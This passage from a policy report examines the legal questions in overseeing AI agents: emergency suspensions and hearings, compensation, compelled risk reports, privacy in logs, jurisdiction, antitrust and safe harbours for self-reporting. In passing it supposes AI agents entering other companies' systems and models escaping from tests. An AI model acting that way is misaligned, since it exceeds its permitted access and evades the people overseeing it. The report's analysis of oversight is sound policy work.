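### Can officials stop an agent before a hearing?

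A company would normally expect a hearing before an authority shuts down its system. The hearing can reveal that a monitor was faulty, or that an apparent attack was a test on the company's own computers. But agents can do a great deal of harm while a company spends a week preparing for a hearing, and American courts have long allowed officials to act first in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy 47 barrels of rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

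Courts now weigh three factors: what the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would help, and how badly a delay would harm the public. The second factor makes the quality of the measurement a legal question as well as a technical one. An AI monitor whose alarms are false 99 times in 100 could justify holding a payment for a few minutes, but hardly a week's suspension. Proof that an agent had entered another company's systems would support much stronger action.

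The Supreme Court examined something much like a trigger in Barry v. Barchi (1979). After a harness race in New York, a horse tested positive for a drug, and officials suspended its trainer for 15 days. The Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, because the test was good evidence and the public had an interest in honest racing. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because the state didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified.

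A mining law fared better in court in 1981. It required federal inspectors to close a surface mine at once if they found an immediate danger to the public, but the owner could ask for temporary relief and the government had to reply within five days. The 72-hour suspension suggested earlier for an agent that enters another company's systems would fit these precedents well. An emergency order with no fixed length would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the law guaranteed a hearing within days.

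EU law protects a similar right to be heard. The AI Act applies procedural rules that normally give developers of general-purpose models at least ten working days to comment before a decision. In an urgent case the authority can decide first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data because the service was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis, as Reed and colleagues recount. OpenAI changed the service, which returned about four weeks later. The ban shows that a regulator can stop a widely used AI product quickly under ordinary law, but it also cut off every Italian user, including those whose use harmed nobody.

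EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable, no stricter than necessary, and not excessive for their purpose. Before suspending the whole purchasing agent, a regulator would have to consider whether blocking its payments was enough. Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that regulators should clarify what they could require when models escape from tests, which might include limits on internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Such limits would let research continue while removing the most direct route to other people's computers.

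### Who pays for a wrongful stop?

Innocent firms often bear the cost of a regulator's mistake. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration warned consumers about certain tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak, and the market for them collapsed. Investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to peppers. Tomato growers sued for compensation and lost in 2015 because the agency had only issued a warning and hadn't ordered anyone to stop selling. An order to shut down an AI system would support a stronger claim, but American courts rarely treat a short interruption of business as a taking of property.

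The EU pays compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. After its courts annulled the Commission's ban on a merger involving the French company Schneider Electric, Schneider sued over its loss from having to sell the other firm. The Commission had failed to let Schneider respond properly to one of its objections. Even so, the Court of Justice in 2009 rejected the claim for most of the loss and let Schneider recover only some of its procedural costs.

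A regulator that had to pay generous compensation for unjustified suspensions would hesitate in the first hours of an attack, when speed matters most. Without any compensation, officials could ignore the cost of their errors, and customers who did nothing wrong would bear the losses. For example, if a fault in a general model led to the suspension of every agent built on it, a manufacturer that relies on one of those agents might lose €20,000 a day because its spare parts don't arrive. A fund that developers pay into could cover such direct losses when a reviewer finds that the suspension was unjustified. The money would not come from the regulator's budget, but a published record of payments would show how often officials were wrong.

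### When is a risk report compelled speech?

The First Amendment protects companies from having to express views they don't hold, which makes some reporting duties vulnerable. Courts readily let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the terms of a lawyer's fee in an advertisement. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found provisions of two California laws likely unconstitutional because they made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. One provision required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material.

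An AI developer could argue that a report on whether its model might deceive people or seek power is also an opinion. The state would reply that drug makers must describe side effects and public companies must describe business risks, and that a report about a product's safety differs from a report about lawful speech. The state's argument is stronger when the report covers cyberattacks than when it covers what a chatbot tells users about politics. Audit laws would be safest if they required facts, such as the time of an incident, the systems an agent entered and the alarms it set off. Independent evaluators could then draw conclusions that the company would not have to endorse.

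### Whose secrets does the log contain?

Even a purchasing agent's log contains personal data. A supplier's employee might mention an illness in an email to explain a late delivery, and the agent would record it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep such data when a law requires it, but only what they need and only for as long as they need it. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will generally have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor would find it hard to justify keeping complete logs for ten years in case they prove useful.

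Most checks don't need the personal details, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. To verify that a person approved a payment, an auditor needs the amount, the account, the time and a code for the approver. The manufacturer could keep the emails separately and delete them sooner.

In the United States, a state audit law might also conflict with the federal Stored Communications Act. Airbnb and HomeAway argued that the Act forbids covered online services from giving customer records to the government without the customer's consent or legal process. New York responded by requiring the platforms to obtain consent by telling hosts that using the service counted as agreeing. An AI company that hosts its customers' conversations could raise the same objection to a live feed. Congress, unlike California, could remove the problem by adding an exception to the Act.

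Trade secrets raise a different concern, since a developer's logs may show competitors how it trains its models. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about research data that pesticide companies had given to the government, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The government might owe compensation if it promised confidentiality and then disclosed the data, but not if the company submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Legislators should therefore decide before collection starts what the regulator may publish.

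### Which government's rule applies?

American states began regulating trucking before Congress did, as they have with AI. Hamilton recounts that the Supreme Court struck down several of the states' rules because they interfered with trade between states, and that Congress took over in 1935. Developers can argue that AI is a clearer case for national rules, because one model serves all 50 states and can't easily have a different threshold in each.

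The states have a good reply in a 2023 Supreme Court decision, which let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farms in other states raised nearly all of the pork that Californians ate. A state can therefore set conditions for products sold there if it treats local and outside firms alike. California would have a weaker case if it ordered a company to stop training a model in a Texas data centre before anyone had offered the model to Californians.

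Congress can override state law. The president can't do so alone, but in December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state trigger could therefore spend its first years in litigation, even if courts eventually upheld it.

The law is harder to enforce against foreign developers. In May 2022 Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of images of faces from the internet. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in 2025. By then the dispute over whether British law applied had lasted more than three years, which is too long for an emergency suspension to wait.

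Reed and colleagues describe two ways to reach suppliers through their customers. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, requires firms that outsource important services to obtain access to the supplier's data and premises for themselves, their auditors and the regulator. Many suppliers now offer these terms to win business. The British Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with failures and submit to annual reviews. Reed and colleagues expect all the major AI developers to become candidates for designation once British finance depends on their models.

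A supplier's home government may object, and different countries' rules for the same model could contradict each other. Contracts avoid some of this conflict because the supplier agrees to them, but a small manufacturer has far less bargaining power than a bank. An authority that can't control a foreign model can still order companies in its own country to stop using it.

### Can companies agree on a threshold?

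Developers could adopt common thresholds faster than any legislature could impose them, but competitors that agree to limit their products risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

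Plaintiffs challenging an agreement between AI companies to delay their best models can cite a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court could reject the AI companies' safety arguments for the same reason.

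The companies' best reply is that they made no agreement. Each can legally slow down for its own reasons, and businesses can legally join in asking the government for regulation, even if it would hurt their rivals. Public statements in favour of a slowdown seem much closer to lobbying than to a secret deal. The legal risk would grow if the companies exchanged release dates or promised to punish anyone who moved first.

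Safety can also suffer when competitors cooperate. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. AI companies that agreed on a common threshold might likewise choose one that none of them would find expensive to meet. Developers can share details of attacks and faulty monitors with much less risk, but a public authority should set the threshold. That would protect the companies from most antitrust claims and make it harder for them to choose a lenient threshold.

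### Who answers for an agent?

On 30 October 2026 Britain's financial regulator (FCA), competition authority (CMA), data protection regulator (ICO) and communications regulator (Ofcom) issued a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will cooperate as more people use them.

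The statement builds on the DRCF's March paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, one agent can fall under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at the same time, which exposes gaps in regulation designed for separate sectors. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of firms that sell personal agents (DRCF, 2026).

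When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said the same day that the usual consumer law applies to Muse. Meta must describe the product clearly, include important information and offer fair terms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

If regulators rely on existing law, they can act without waiting for Parliament, and customers know whom to blame. But the firm that answers to the customer may know little about the model inside its product. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with that firm and also hold developers and intermediaries accountable for the risks they create.

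### Does it pay a firm not to look?

Once a firm is responsible for its agent, a record of what the agent did can become evidence against it. Reed and colleagues explain that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, whereas one that monitors carefully can't, and may also have a duty to intervene. A firm is in the worst position if it learns of a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to be responsible for it. Evidence gathered under one area of law can also be used under another. If a bank's monitoring under FCA rules reveals bias in its lending, the record might also prove breaches of the EU's AI Act and data protection law.

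Invented figures for the purchasing agent show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a serious incident costs the manufacturer €100,000, plus a €500,000 fine if the regulator can prove fault. Monitoring costs €5,000 a year and halves the number of incidents, but makes fault much easier to prove.

| Policy | Yearly chance of an incident | Chance of proving fault | Expected yearly cost to the manufacturer |
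|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10% | 20% | €20,000 |
| Monitoring | 5% | 90% | €32,500 |
| Monitoring, with the fine cut to €150,000 for prompt reports | 5% | 90% | €16,750 |
| No monitoring, with fault presumed if logs are missing | 10% | 90% | €55,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, the manufacturer saves €12,500 a year by not monitoring, although twice as many incidents occur. Either remedy in the last two rows would make monitoring the cheaper choice.

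The incentive is not always this bad, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as a fault in itself. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to set up a proper safety oversight system, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. Records can also help a careful firm. Soares reports that the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. Gianmarco Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI developer to say that it didn't want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. If they examine its precautions, the developer could use good logs as evidence.

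Safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for firms that report their own failures, have long been used in other fields. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of a fine for a company that isn't a repeat offender if it finds the violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60.

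An AI safe harbour should be similarly narrow. Without limits, a developer could release a reckless agent, report each disaster promptly and pay almost nothing. The safe harbour should therefore reduce fines only for unintentional failures that the firm reports quickly and with complete logs, and it should not affect compensation for victims. A presumption of fault when logs are missing would deal with firms that choose not to monitor their agents, though a small firm would need a way to show that it lost its logs by accident.

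A bank that reports a faulty agent to one regulator may still face a fine from another, even if the first has promised leniency. Britain's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account when it chooses a penalty, but that doesn't bind the FCA, and a British regulator's promise doesn't bind an authority in Paris. The four DRCF members could start by agreeing to treat a prompt report to any one of them as a prompt report to all.
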